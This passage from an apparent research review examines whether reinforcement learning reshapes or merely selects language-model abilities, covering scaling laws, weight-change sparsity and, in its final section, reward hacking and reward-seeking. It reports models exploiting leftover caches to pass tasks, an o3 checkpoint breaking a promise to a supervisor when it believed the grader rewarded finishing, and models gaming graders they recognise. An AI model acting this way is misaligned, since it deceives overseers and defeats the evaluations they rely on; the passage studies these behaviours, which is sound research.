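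Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of 100 test puzzles with 128 attempts at each, which puts its average success rate below about 1 in 4,000 with 95% confidence. RL that rewarded only complete solutions made no progress, as expected when every rollout earns the same score. Rewarding the share of test cases a program passed improved the model at first, but progress stalled after about 100 steps, with fewer than 0.01% of programs passing every test.

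Sun and colleagues then switched back to rewarding only complete solutions. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps, then climbed abruptly, and the trained model solved the whole test set. They call this "grokking", a term for sudden learning after a long plateau. Under a plain policy gradient, a behaviour that starts out rare should follow such a curve. At 768 rollouts per step, a success rate of 0.01% yields about one success every 13 steps.

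The same model ended with a success rate of either zero or nearly 100% on the same puzzles, depending on the reward. This is the clearest evidence in the published experiments for the selection view. It also shows that pass@k can mislead, since a model that failed 12,800 times needed only a few hundred more training steps to succeed reliably.

But the method failed on a harder family of puzzles, where partial credit rose a little and then stalled, and the model never produced a complete solution. Sun and colleagues also tried practice on easier puzzles instead of partial credit. Practice on matching patterns in the tape prepared the model for the target puzzles, which also involve patterns, but practice on treating the tape as a binary number didn't, although it was about as hard. The starting model therefore still influenced the result, because RL needed a path of partial successes that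 began with something the model could already do.

In another experiment, Sun and colleagues trained the model to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. After RL on six basic types of simulation, it solved 70% to 85% of new problems at the same level, but fewer than 10% at the hardest level tested. It also solved 60% to 70% of problems that combined two types, up from almost none. Its success rate stayed near zero on problems that needed a different kind of insight, such as spotting a starting position that makes the motion repeat perfectly. Sun and colleagues suggest that skills combine more easily in code than in mathematics because a programmer can join two working modules.

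When a task gives no partial credit, a developer can supply solutions instead. In *CoScale-RL*, Chen, Gao and Wu (2026) started with Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very weak model, and a set of problems in combinatorics and probability. They estimate that a problem the model solves 0.1% of the time may need 10,000 or more rollouts per step to give a stable signal. So they first fine-tuned the model on several written solutions per problem, some of them from a much stronger model, and ran RL only on problems it then solved at least 5% of the time. Accuracy on one benchmark rose from 2.6% to 14.2%, compared with 3.5% for RL without the extra solutions. The stronger model and the collected solutions provided the new ability, and RL made it more reliable.

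### A chess experiment on the whole pipeline

Most of these experiments started from models that other developers had pretrained, which makes it hard to tell whether the base model had already seen something similar to a "new" solution. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, by Jingyan Shen, Ang Li and colleagues (July 2026), addressed this by training chess models from scratch. A chess position has few legal moves, and a chess engine can judge any of them, so the researchers could track each candidate move during RL.

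The researchers pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion weights on up to 52 billion tokens of human games from the website Lichess. The vocabulary had 81 tokens, and each move took four tokens. They removed every game that reached a position in the training or test puzzles. They then used supervised fine-tuning to train the models on reasoning traces that contained only chess moves, with no words. To make a trace, they sampled several continuations of a position from a pretrained model and joined them into one sequence. A chess engine then picked the best continuation as the answer.

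In the RL stage, the model had to solve puzzles with a single correct line of play. It earned a reward of 1 if it found every move and 0 otherwise. The researchers ran RL from 36 combinations of model size and amount of pretraining, with four sizes ranging from 20 million to 680 million weights.

**The scaling law.** The pass rate after RL followed a simple rule over the range they tested:

$$R = f(L) + g(N, T)\,\left(\log_{10} C_{\text{RL}} - \log_{10} C_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

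Here $L$ is the pretraining loss, $N$ the number of weights, $T$ the number of pretraining tokens and $C_{\text{RL}}$ the compute used for RL. $C_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference amount of RL compute, which Shen and colleagues set at $10^{20}$ FLOP. The first term is the pass rate at that reference amount, and the second adds or subtracts a fixed number of points for every tenfold change in RL compute.

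The fitted function is roughly $f(L) = 0.03 + 130\,e^{-12.85L}$, so lowering the loss from 0.50 to 0.45 raises the pass rate from 24% to 43% with the same RL compute. Pretraining also affects how much additional RL compute helps. In refits that each left out one model size, a tenfold increase in pretraining tokens added 1.6 to 1.9 points to the gain from every tenfold increase in RL compute, and a tenfold larger model added 0.4 to 1.4 points.

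Pretraining loss predicted how the models ranked after RL, with a rank correlation of magnitude 0.93 at the smallest amount of RL compute and 0.99 at the largest. Under the selection view, the starting point should matter less as RL grows, but here it mattered slightly more. Models with more pretraining also improved faster during RL, which tended to widen the gaps between models. The smallest models trained long enough to level off, and Shen and colleagues estimated their ceilings at 12% to 47%, with higher ceilings for models with lower loss. These results support the steering view, at least over these budgets.

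Shen and colleagues repeated the experiment with a language model of about 1 billion weights, trained mostly on mathematical text. They saved it at 14 points between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens and ran RL from each saved version. Again, a lower loss predicted a higher score after RL, and models with more pretraining improved faster.

This law predicts how best to divide any compute budget between pretraining and RL. The predicted best RL share rises with the budget, from about 20% of FLOP where the 50-million-weight model is the best choice to about 28% where the 680-million-weight model is. The measured runs behaved similarly, with the best share for the 20-million-weight model rising from 5% to 32% as its budget grew. The share rises because pretraining loss approaches a floor, so additional tokens help less and less, while in the formula each tenfold increase in RL compute adds the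 same number of points. In a real run those gains would eventually shrink, as they did in Khatri and colleagues' S-shaped curves.

These shares are in FLOP. At the midpoints of Denain and Wu's utilization ranges, 28% of the FLOP would be about 44% of the GPU-hours. The shares also depend on the goal, which here is to maximize success on a single attempt. When the goal was at least one success in 16 attempts (pass@16), RL barely helped the larger models, and more pretraining was often the better use of compute.

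The law predicted runs it hadn't been fitted to with a typical error of about 2 points. When Shen and colleagues fitted it without any of the largest model's runs, the error for those runs rose to about 5 points. This is a reason for caution about extending the law to a frontier training run, which uses about 100,000 times more compute than the largest budget in their calculation.

To see where the gains came from, Shen and colleagues followed one 50-million-weight model through 750 RL steps. For each puzzle position, they sampled 128 reasoning traces and averaged the probability the model gave each legal move. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that were already among the model's top three. On harder puzzles, it more often raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the top three, but it also more often strengthened wrong moves in positions where the correct move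 stayed outside the top three.

In one very hard puzzle, the pretrained model put about 95% of its probability on a wrong move and almost none on the right one. Supervised fine-tuning spread the probability over many moves. RL then made the right move the most likely, though a different wrong move kept a substantial share.

The 5% threshold makes these discoveries less dramatic than they sound. The chess positions in these puzzles have roughly 24 legal moves, so choosing at random would give each move about a 4% chance. A move with a 5% chance has a 56% chance of turning up at least once in 16 attempts. In Sun and colleagues' puzzles, correct solutions were initially at least a couple of hundred times rarer. The chess result shows that RL can overturn a strong preference for the wrong move, but not that it can find something the starting model would almost never try.

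Shen and colleagues tested Karan and Du's idea directly, and their results count against pure sharpening. They looked for the single exponent $\alpha$ that best turned the fine-tuned model's move probabilities into the RL-trained model's. After 750 steps the best exponent was 1.35, so RL did sharpen the distribution on average, but sharpening accounted for only 17% of the difference between the two models. It explained nearly all of the difference in some positions and almost none in others. Training on checked rewards therefore changed the model in ways that resampling the starting model with a single exponent could not reproduce.

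The strengthening of wrong moves probably has a similar cause to the drop in pass@k that Yue and colleagues saw. Most of the RL puzzles were easy, and committing firmly to a favourite move works on easy puzzles. The model carries this habit over to puzzles it almost never solves, where the reward rarely corrects it. In its reasoning traces after RL, the model considered more alternative moves at each point but didn't look further ahead, and it still rarely found lines of more than five moves.

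### Why small models and chess may mislead

Rare solutions are much easier to find by exploration in chess than in language. A chess puzzle has a couple of dozen options at each move, so even a poor model gives the correct one some probability, whereas a mathematical proof can go wrong in a practically unlimited number of ways. The puzzles were harder in another respect, because they gave none of the partial credit that got Sun and colleagues' model started. Shen and colleagues say that their numbers are not predictions for language models.

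Small models also give RL fewer successes to learn from. Chen and colleagues' half-billion-weight model learned little from RL alone because it solved so few problems to begin with. Recent base models start out much more capable. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that two other developers' base models, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base and Nemotron-3-Super-120B-A12B-Base, can solve difficult tasks without worked examples, though only occasionally. It therefore recommends scoring base models with pass@k. Having more of these occasional successes helps RL under either view, because steering has more abilities to strengthen and selection has more candidates to choose from.

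The most important difference may be the tasks. Nearly all of these experiments use problems with short answers, because the pass@k test is practical there. At Microsoft AI's median of 93 minutes per software rollout, 1,024 attempts at one task would take about 1,600 hours of running time. Researchers therefore have the most trouble checking what the base model could already do on the tasks that take up a growing part of frontier RL. Those tasks also involve many steps, so combining skills should matter most there.

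The mathematics that AI systems proved in 2026 went beyond anything in their training text. In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open problem about how hard it is to find approximate solutions. Scott Aaronson's post *The Mathocalypse* reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction. But a new proof isn't evidence that RL in particular supplied the missing ability. The model may have found it through a very long search while answering, using skills that RL had only made more reliable, and the proof doesn't show how much the search and RL each contributed.

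## How far reinforcement learning moves the weights and the outputs

RL can make a rare solution common while leaving most of the model unchanged. The steering view holds only if the change is local in this way, even where RL finds something new. But a change can be small in the weights and large in behaviour, or the reverse, so the two have to be measured separately.

### Two distances

The usual measure of distance between outputs is the KL divergence, which many RL objectives also use as a penalty. For two probability distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same outcomes, it is

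$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \ln \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

It averages, over the outcomes that $P$ produces, the log of how much likelier each one is under $P$ than under $Q$. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. Suppose a base model answers a question correctly 1% of the time and the RL-trained model 50% of the time. The trained model's divergence from the base model is

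$$0.5 \ln \frac{0.5}{0.01} + 0.5 \ln \frac{0.5}{0.99} \approx 1.96 - 0.34 = 1.61 \text{ nats}$$

Swapping the two models gives only 0.64 nats, so the order matters. Divergences also add up over a text, so two models that differ by an average of 0.01 nats per token differ by 100 nats over an attempt of 10,000 tokens.

One can measure how far training moves the weights by dividing the size of the change by the size of the original weights, treating each set as one long vector. This ratio can be tiny even when the outputs change a great deal. Suppose the log odds of an answer are the sum of a million terms, each a weight of about 1 multiplied by an input of +1 or −1. Moving every weight by 0.00001 in the direction that raises the log odds changes the weights by only 0.001%. But together these changes add 10 to the log odds, which multiplies the odds by about 22,000 and would raise a probability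 of 0.1% to about 96%. Conversely, reordering the units of a hidden layer along with their connections changes nearly every stored number in the matrices on either side of it but leaves the outputs identical.

*What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) reports a relative weight change of only 0.001% after a real RL run on a model with 14 billion weights.

### How many weights change

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared public models before and after RL and counted the weights whose stored values stayed the same. RL left 68.5% to 96% of the weights unchanged, whereas supervised fine-tuning left 6% to 15% unchanged. In DeepSeek's R1-Zero, 86% were unchanged, so 5.3 million rollouts changed about 94 billion of the model's 671 billion weights.

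They then repeated the training from the starting model, freezing every weight except those that had changed in the original run. One model reached 72.2% accuracy on competition mathematics, against 69.8% in the original run, so training the other weights had evidently been unnecessary.

Many weights appear unchanged after RL because of rounding. Developers usually store weights in a 16-bit format called bfloat16, whose neighbouring values differ by roughly 0.4% to 0.8%, and rounding erases most updates smaller than that. When Shenfeld and colleagues repeated their RL runs in 32-bit arithmetic, they got identical performance with almost no unchanged weights. The count also depends heavily on what qualifies as a change. When Verma counted only weights that moved by more than 1% of the typical spread of weights in their matrix, none qualified.

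*The Path Not Taken* recounts with a test designed for bfloat16 and finds that RL left 36% to 92% of weights unchanged, against 0.6% to 18.8% for supervised fine-tuning. The RL range reaches much lower than in the earlier count. The lowest figures belong to the ProRL models, which were trained for over 3,000 steps on a mixture of mathematics, code, science and puzzles. They kept only 36% to 38% of their stored weights, while three shorter runs from the same 1.5-billion-weight model, each on a single subject, kept 46% to 54%. Different data and settings may explain part of this difference, but it is consistent with change spreading to more weights as training continues.

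A single step changes an even smaller share of the weights. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) reports that about 99% of stored weights stay the same from one step to the next, and Fireworks AI's *frontier rl is cheaper than you think* gives over 98% for a one-terabyte model. Engineers can therefore send only the differences to the GPUs that generate rollouts, but the per-step figure is a poor guide to the total change. If each step changed a fresh random 1% of the weights, only about 2% would remain untouched after 400 steps. R1-Zero's 86% unchanged after thousands of steps therefore means that RL keeps returning to the same weights, or that many changes cancel. Mukherjee and colleagues found some of both. In one run, 72% of the weights never changed, 8% changed and then changed back, and 20% ended up different.

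*SparseRL-Sync* (2026) explains that the underlying 32-bit update changes nearly every weight, even when 99% of the stored values stay the same. RL therefore adjusts almost the whole network rather than a small module, but most of the changes are too small to alter the stored values.

### Where the change goes

A weight matrix amplifies some combinations of its inputs, called its principal directions, much more than others, and changing these directions tends to disrupt what the model already does. *The Path Not Taken* finds that supervised fine-tuning rotates them noticeably, while RL hardly does. RL mostly changes other weights, especially small ones, where a tiny update is enough to change the stored value. The same pattern appeared in models trained with RL on web research, software repair and other agent tasks.

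To test whether the base model causes this, the researchers scrambled two layers of a 4-billion-weight model with rotations and reorderings that left its outputs the same, then ran RL again. The overlap between the weights changed in this run and those changed in an ordinary run fell to chance in the scrambled layers but stayed high in the others. The arrangement of weights that pretraining produced therefore guides which weights RL changes. This is good evidence for the steering view.

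The base model only loosely determines which weights RL changes, though. Five RL runs from one base model, with different data and algorithms, changed overlapping sets of weights. For pairs of runs, the number of weights in one layer changed by both, divided by the number changed by either, averaged about 0.58, compared with about 0.43 expected by chance. Different rewards could still lead to different models.

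RL also seems to need very few adjustable numbers. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes a weight matrix $W$ and trains a small correction to it:

$$W' = W + \gamma B A$$

At rank 1, $B$ is a single column and $A$ a single row, so the correction to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 8,192 adjustable numbers instead of 16.8 million. *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that RL with rank-1 corrections performed as well as RL on all the weights of Llama 3.1 8B for school and competition mathematics. On a larger set of problems with Qwen3-8B-Base, corrections of several ranks and full training followed almost the same learning curve. All of these runs also produced longer reasoning, with backtracking and self-checking.

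Thinking Machines had expected this from an estimate of how much information the training provides. About 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each give at most 320,000 bits of feedback, and a rank-1 LoRA for this model has 3 million parameters to store them. Thinking Machines predicts that LoRA could also reproduce R1-Zero.

The LoRA result is compatible with Mukherjee and colleagues' finding that the weight changes from ordinary RL have nearly full rank. Rank counts every direction, however slight the change along it, so a full-rank change can still put most of its size into a few directions. The LoRA result also shows only that a low-rank change is sufficient, not that RL produces one when nothing restricts it.

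Supervised training can work with even smaller changes. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, trained one vector per layer and added it to the model's internal state, using the same vector for every input. Across 17 tasks and 18 models, average accuracy rose from 62.0% to 74.6%, while LoRA at rank 8 reached 74.5%. A vector that is the same for every input can't contain a method for solving each problem, so the base model must already have had the method. They did not test RL, and most of their tasks have short answers, so the result may not extend to long reasoning.

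Small corrections to the weights are therefore common, but the example with a million terms shows why they don't settle the question. A model that has learned to backtrack and check its work behaves quite differently, even if the whole change to its weights fits in a rank-1 correction.

### How far the outputs move

Shenfeld and colleagues tested whether changes in a model's weights or changes in its outputs better predict forgetting. They trained a small network on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, then trained it further only to tell even digits from odd ones, and measured how much it forgot about clothing. The divergence between the old and new models' outputs on the digit task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while three measures of weight change explained between 34% and 58%. Some models forgot little despite large weight changes, and others forgot a lot despite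 small ones. In language models, output divergence explained 71% of the variation.

Their earlier comparison, in which RL kept a 3-billion-weight model closer to its starting point than supervised fine-tuning did, is therefore more informative than a count of unchanged weights. But RL isn't the only method with this advantage. In the digit experiment, they also worked out the perfectly correct set of labels closest to the starting model's own answers, and supervised training on those labels caused less forgetting than RL.

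Mukherjee and colleagues found the same thing in the weights. Supervised training on a model's own correct answers left 91% of its weights unchanged, while preference training on unfamiliar text left only about 7% unchanged. Removing the penalty for distance from the reference policy made hardly any difference (68.8% unchanged without it, 69.8% with it). *Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates* (2026) covers training in which a teacher model corrects every token of the student's own attempts. This gives far more feedback than a single pass-or-fail score, yet the weight changes were again small and concentrated. Training seems to stay local more because the model learns from its own samples than because the reward carries little information.

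Like the clipping rule, however, this limits each step but not the whole run. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the distance moved. Suppose each step moves the model by $10^{-7}$ nats per token. If 1,000 steps point in unrelated directions, the total is about $10^{-4}$ nats per token, or 1 nat over an attempt of 10,000 tokens. If they all point the same way, the total is 0.1 nats per token, or 1,000 nats over the attempt.

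Small differences between a base model and its RL-trained version can add up over long agent tasks. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) measured how likely a base model would be to write what its RL-trained version wrote. The base model assigned the trained model's single actions about the same likelihood as its own, but assigned the trained model's whole attempts a much lower likelihood. When the paper paired attempts of similar length at the same task, the total log-likelihood ratios of the two models' attempts differed by 185.9 nats on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, and by 805.8 nats on BFCL, a test of using software tools.

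These numbers are much larger than success alone requires. If the base model solves a task once in a million attempts and the trained model solves it 99% of the time, the smallest possible shift between them is about 18 nats, even when the divergences in both directions are added together. The comparison is rough, because a gap in log-likelihood ratios isn't exactly a KL divergence. Still, most of the shift must lie in how the agent words, orders and carries out its work. This is a problem for the idea that RL settles on the nearest successful policy, though many of the differences could be harmless differences in style.

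### How long the measured runs were

A training run that uses as much compute for RL as for pretraining could generate around 750 million rollouts, based on the illustrative numbers used earlier. All four main measurements cover much less training.

| Measurement | Largest language model | Longest run |
|---|---|---|
| Mukherjee and colleagues | 671 billion weights (R1-Zero) | 5.3 million rollouts, under 1% of the parity figure |
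| *The Path Not Taken* | 30 billion weights | Over 3,000 steps, on a model with 1.5 billion weights |
| Thinking Machines | 8 billion weights | 320,000 rollouts in the run with a published count |
| Shenfeld and colleagues | 3 billion weights | Dozens of runs, with frontier scale left open |

*PRISM* (2026) followed two model families through 960 RL steps. Most of the movement in the weights came in the first 200 to 400 steps and then slowed, although RL kept changing additional weights. Runs from a base model and from a version with extra training before RL differed by less than 20% in how far the weights moved, but they ended with different abilities. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) examined saved versions of the models that Qi and colleagues had trained. The share of unchanged weights fell steadily as RL continued, while accuracy went up and down.

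Flattening fits the steering view, but the models may simply have learned all they could from a fixed set of tasks, as may also have happened in Khatri and colleagues' experiments.

### Selecting among variants of the base model

If many useful models lie near the base model, a developer could find one by trying nearby models and selecting one that works, without gradient descent.

In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) tried one such method, evolution strategies. In each round they made 30 copies of a model, added small random noise to all of each copy's weights, and scored the copies on the task. They then moved the original weights towards the copies that scored well and away from those that scored badly. Their main task was Countdown, the number puzzle that Park and colleagues also used.

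| Model | Accuracy before training | Best result with RL | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 0.1% | 0.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 10.0% | 32.5% | 60.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 31.2% | 55.1% | 66.8% |

RL on the smallest model had almost no successes to learn from. Adding noise to the weights can produce a model that generates outputs the original almost never would, so searching this way isn't limited to the original's own samples. For models this small, then, the dependence on the starting model's successes comes partly from the training method.

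Evolution strategies also moved the outputs less than RL did when Qiu and colleagues rewarded a 7-billion-weight model for short answers. Evolution strategies and RL reached similar rewards (0.919 and 0.911), but RL ended about twice as far from the starting model in KL divergence, even though only RL was penalized for distance. With the penalty weak or absent, RL sometimes produced strings of meaningless symbols, which earned a high reward because they were short, while evolution strategies did not. Qiu and colleagues think this is because evolution strategies reward whole neighbourhoods of models, and a single trick seldom still works after random changes to the weights.

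Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, removed the repeated rounds. They made up to 5,000 random variants of a pretrained model, tested each on a small set of problems, kept the best 50 and chose each answer by a vote among them. Keeping the top 1% provides only about 6.6 bits of selection. Yet for the same training compute, the method mostly matched or beat RL on models with up to 8 billion weights. On a cluster of 200 chips, it brought a 7-billion-weight model to 70% on Countdown in 3.2 minutes.

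They explain this by how common good variants are. The share of random variants that beat the original rose steadily with model size, from half a billion weights to 32 billion. The variants that gained most on one task usually lost on others. The method failed completely on networks without pretraining. On this account, pretraining surrounds a large model with many slightly different models, each better at something. A developer can therefore select among them while staying close to the original weights, and has more variety to choose from than if every nearby model behaved the same.

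Some of the improvement was shallow. For a 3-billion-weight model on school mathematics problems, about three fifths of the gain came from putting answers in the format the checker required. The rest came from solving problems the original model had got wrong.

Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced the gains but doubt the explanation. They kept the model frozen, added a fixed random bias to its scores for each possible next token, then selected and voted in the same way. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 63.3% to 81.3%, compared with 80.7% for 5,000 variants with changed weights. On Countdown, voting over ordinary samples without selection matched the weight changes (92.1% compared with 91.7%). Selection still mattered for weaker models because it kept unreliable variants out of the vote.

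The gains show that the original model could already produce the right answers fairly often and that selection and voting bring them out, not that the nearby models contain new abilities. Dufour and colleagues don't rule out useful structure around the pretrained weights, and Qiu and colleagues' results for single models, without voting, are harder to explain this way. Gan and Isola also found that the gains levelled off with more variants and larger models. They suggest that further gains on these tasks may require moving beyond the neighbourhood of the pretrained weights, where good solutions could again be rare.

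### If RL compute rose a hundredfold

On the steering view, a hundred times more RL on the same base model should move it only a little further. The weights' distance from the base model should level off, as it did in *PRISM*, and scores on unrelated tasks should hold. The search per task would grow from about 13 bits at parity to about 20, so succeeding at even the hardest tasks RL newly reaches would require a shift of only about 14 nats from the base model. Runs with different rewards should keep changing overlapping sets of weights.

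If the selection view is right, both distances should keep growing, because further training keeps raising the probability of whatever earns reward. The clearest sign would be two different base models becoming more alike in behaviour when trained on the same reward, while two copies of one base model drift apart when trained on different rewards. On the nested view, each run could stay close to its base model while the developer's choices decide which of the nearby models gets released.

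Thinking Machines cites evidence that a network can store about 2 bits per weight. At that rate, the feedback from a run at parity, at most 750 million bits, would fit in a LoRA of about rank 140 on an 8-billion-weight model. A hundred times as much RL would supply up to 75 billion bits. That is more than the 16 billion bits the whole 8-billion-weight model could store, but under 4% of the capacity of a model with a trillion weights. If most of those bits carry new information, the bit count also implies that small models should run out of capacity and start losing what they learned in pretraining, while the largest ones could still store the training as a fairly small change.

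## Whether more reinforcement learning changes what a model pursues

RL can change what a model pursues while leaving the network close to its pretrained state. A model's aims, such as helping the user or getting a high score, are whatever best explains its choices across many situations. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* uses "motivations" in much the same way, to mean high-level features inside the network between the input and the choice of words, without claiming that models feel desires.

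On the steering view, a trained model's aims come mostly from the characters that the base model can already play, as in the persona selection model. A hundred times more RL should then make the Assistant more skilful but leave its character roughly unchanged, so a developer could settle that character early and use RL freely to improve the model's abilities. On the selection view, a model's aims come to follow whatever earns reward, as the behavioral selection model describes. Heavy RL would then gradually wear away the character the developer had settled on, and two models that began with different characters should end up alike.

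The two predictions are hard to tell apart because a model that aims to help and one that aims for a high score behave the same way whenever the grader rewards helping. The models behave differently only when the grader rewards something other than what the developer wants.

### Reward hacking and reward-seeking

Flawed tasks create such cases, and developers now produce tasks in enormous numbers. Cursor's synthetic tasks for Composer 2.5 included rebuilding deleted features. In one, the model found a leftover cache from a Python type checker, worked out its file format and recovered the deleted function's signature. In another, it found compiled Java code and decompiled it to reconstruct a third-party programming interface. Cursor had not expected these workarounds and caught them with AI monitoring tools. It attributes them to the large scale of its synthetic tasks, and says they became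 more sophisticated as the model became more capable.

These are reward hacks, since the model earned its reward without doing the work the task was meant to teach. They are weak evidence about the model's aims, because a resourceful programmer who had to restore a lost feature might also look in the cache. Cursor does not report how often the hacks happened.

In *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, Alexander Meinke of Apollo Research (2026) distinguishes reward hacking from reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about what would score well and acts on the answer. A game-playing agent that steered its boat in circles to collect points was hacking its reward, but it wasn't seeking reward because it had no concept of one. Conversely, a reward-seeking model might consider hard-coding the answers to some unit tests, but solve the task properly because it concludes that a grader would probably notice.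 It does what the developer wanted, but would stop if it thought nobody was checking.

### Teaching a model what its grader wants

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by changing what a model believed about its grader and checking whether its behaviour changed. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which behaviour depends causally on beliefs about what the grader rewards. The definition covers models that want approval for its own sake and models that want it to protect some other goal.

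The researchers fine-tuned each model on about 20 million tokens of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and training manuals, that described what the grader and some other authority preferred. They did not put these preferences in the prompt because models often recognize this as a test. GPT-5.5, for example, treated a stated conflict between grader and user as an evaluation and wrote the code the user would like. The documents never described how an AI system responded, since the model might have copied the response.

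The preferences concerned harmless matters of coding style, such as whether to build a list with a loop or with Python's shorter list comprehension. Describing one authority at a time did not work. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned from the documents that EU law required comprehensions, concluded that the leadership would want to comply, and switched to comprehensions. The researchers therefore described two authorities with opposite preferences, and then trained a second copy of the model with the preferences swapped. If $R(G_f, D_{\neg f})$ is how often the model uses style $f$ when it believes that the grader $G$ wants it and the other authority $D$ doesn't, the measure is

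$$\Delta_f = \text{logit}\, R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{logit}\, R(G_{\neg f}, D_f), \qquad \text{logit}\, R = \ln \frac{R}{1 - R}$$

A positive gap means the model follows the grader's preference. Using log odds instead of percentages keeps the measure sensitive when the model already uses a style nearly always or nearly never.

Højmark and colleagues first checked the method on three versions of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified each version's target. The grader-pleasing version used comprehensions 81 percentage points more often when the grader wanted them and users didn't than in the reverse case. On three other sets of tasks, the user-pleasing version slightly favoured the grader, partly because the original model already did. The extra training had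 still moved it towards users. The method therefore seems better at detecting a change in a model's preferences than at measuring them in absolute terms.

### Later versions of o3

The main experiment used four checkpoints from one run in which OpenAI trained o3 with RL for capability, without safety training. Højmark and colleagues trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for every combination of three style choices, six pairs of authorities and two directions of preference. They then ran the copies on 14 coding evaluations.

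The gap in favour of the grader grew from the early checkpoints to the late ones, whether the grader was paired with the user, OpenAI's leadership or EU law. Gaps in pairs without the grader stayed flat or changed much less. The growth was clear on short Python tasks, but results were mixed on realistic programming exercises and on coding tasks that included a moral dilemma. On those last two kinds of task, the gap may have shrunk slightly for some pairings.

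Style choices are trivial, so the researchers repeated the test with honesty. In this task the model must promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain file-editing tool, and then finds it needs the tool to finish the job. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and a leadership that insists on honesty. In the other set, the grader rewards honesty and the leadership insists on finishing the task.

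| o3 checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Gap in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The belief about the grader roughly doubled the early checkpoint's odds of breaking its promise and multiplied the late checkpoint's odds by about 68. In one transcript, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treated any broken commitment as a failure and reasoned that the grader ran unit tests. It then made the promise and broke it. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

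The 87% is close to how often the late checkpoint broke its promise before it had seen any documents, so the documents didn't make it much less honest. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty did change its behaviour. This is what one would expect of a reward-seeker, so good behaviour on an honesty test might last only as long as the model believes that honesty earns points.

Another possible explanation is that later checkpoints are better at absorbing and recalling the documents. The comparison between users, leadership and EU law only partly addresses this. If a model had no preference among those three, better recall would not create gaps between them, but it would make an existing preference for the grader easier to see. Højmark and colleagues examined this and several other explanations and found that none adequately accounted for the results. However, the evidence comes from coding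 tasks in a single run on one base model.

Evidence from other models is mixed. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (December 4, 2026), vigji tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with public checkpoints from before and after RL on checkable tasks, and did not find the effect. Olmo's RL run was presumably much smaller than o3's, so both results may be right if reward-seeking develops only in long runs. This explanation is hard to check because nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the experiment on o3's checkpoints.

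Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that an outside group had trained to hack rewards. When the models chose between comprehensions and loops, the average shift towards the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, but from 2 to 15 for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Both models moved in the direction the selection view predicts, but they started and remained far apart, which fits the steering view better (unless one of them had much more training in hacking).

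According to Anthropic's documentation, which Højmark and colleagues summarize, Claude Fable 5 represents easily hackable environments differently from less hackable ones. This distinction grew over training, as did the model's unwritten reasoning about graders. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell, so the representation was helping it earn reward. OpenAI uses the broader term "metagaming" for reasoning about oversight or feedback outside the model's scenario, and this reasoning also increased during o3's training.

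Reward-seeking is a problem for the nested view because a developer can't easily remove it by choosing among runs. A reward-seeker that recognizes an alignment evaluation will do well on it and may outscore a model with better aims. Training against bad behaviour has the same weakness if it only teaches the model what graders check for. In an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, training against scheming generalized significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders.

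### Why a trait spreads during training

If reward-seeking did grow during the o3 run, one would like to know what made it grow. The replicator equation gives a first answer. Let $s_i$ be 1 if option $i$ shows some trait and 0 if it doesn't, so that $\bar s = \sum_i p_i s_i$ is the share of attempts that show the trait. Then

$$\frac{d\bar s}{dt} = \sum_i s_i \, p_i \, (r_i - \bar r) = \text{Cov}(s, r)$$

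The trait spreads at a rate equal to its covariance with reward. Suppose 10% of attempts show the trait, and these succeed 60% of the time while the others succeed 50% of the time. The covariance is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.009, so the trait's share of attempts grows by about 0.9 percentage points per unit of training. Once half of all attempts show it, the same difference in success rates adds 2.5 points per unit.

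Evolutionary biologists know a more general version as the Price equation, which adds a term for change within each type. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the equation to language models. In a toy policy trained with DeepSeek's algorithm GRPO, the reward depended on a hidden measure of each action's quality. A trait that was merely correlated with that quality spread when the correlation was positive and declined when it was negative, although the reward function was the same every time.

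The covariance between a trait and reward depends on the starting model as well as on the reward, because the model tends to produce some behaviours together. If pretraining has taught a model that people who cheat on tests also lie about it, rewarding the cheating may increase the lying too. RL selects, but some behaviours become more common because the base model associates them with the rewarded ones.

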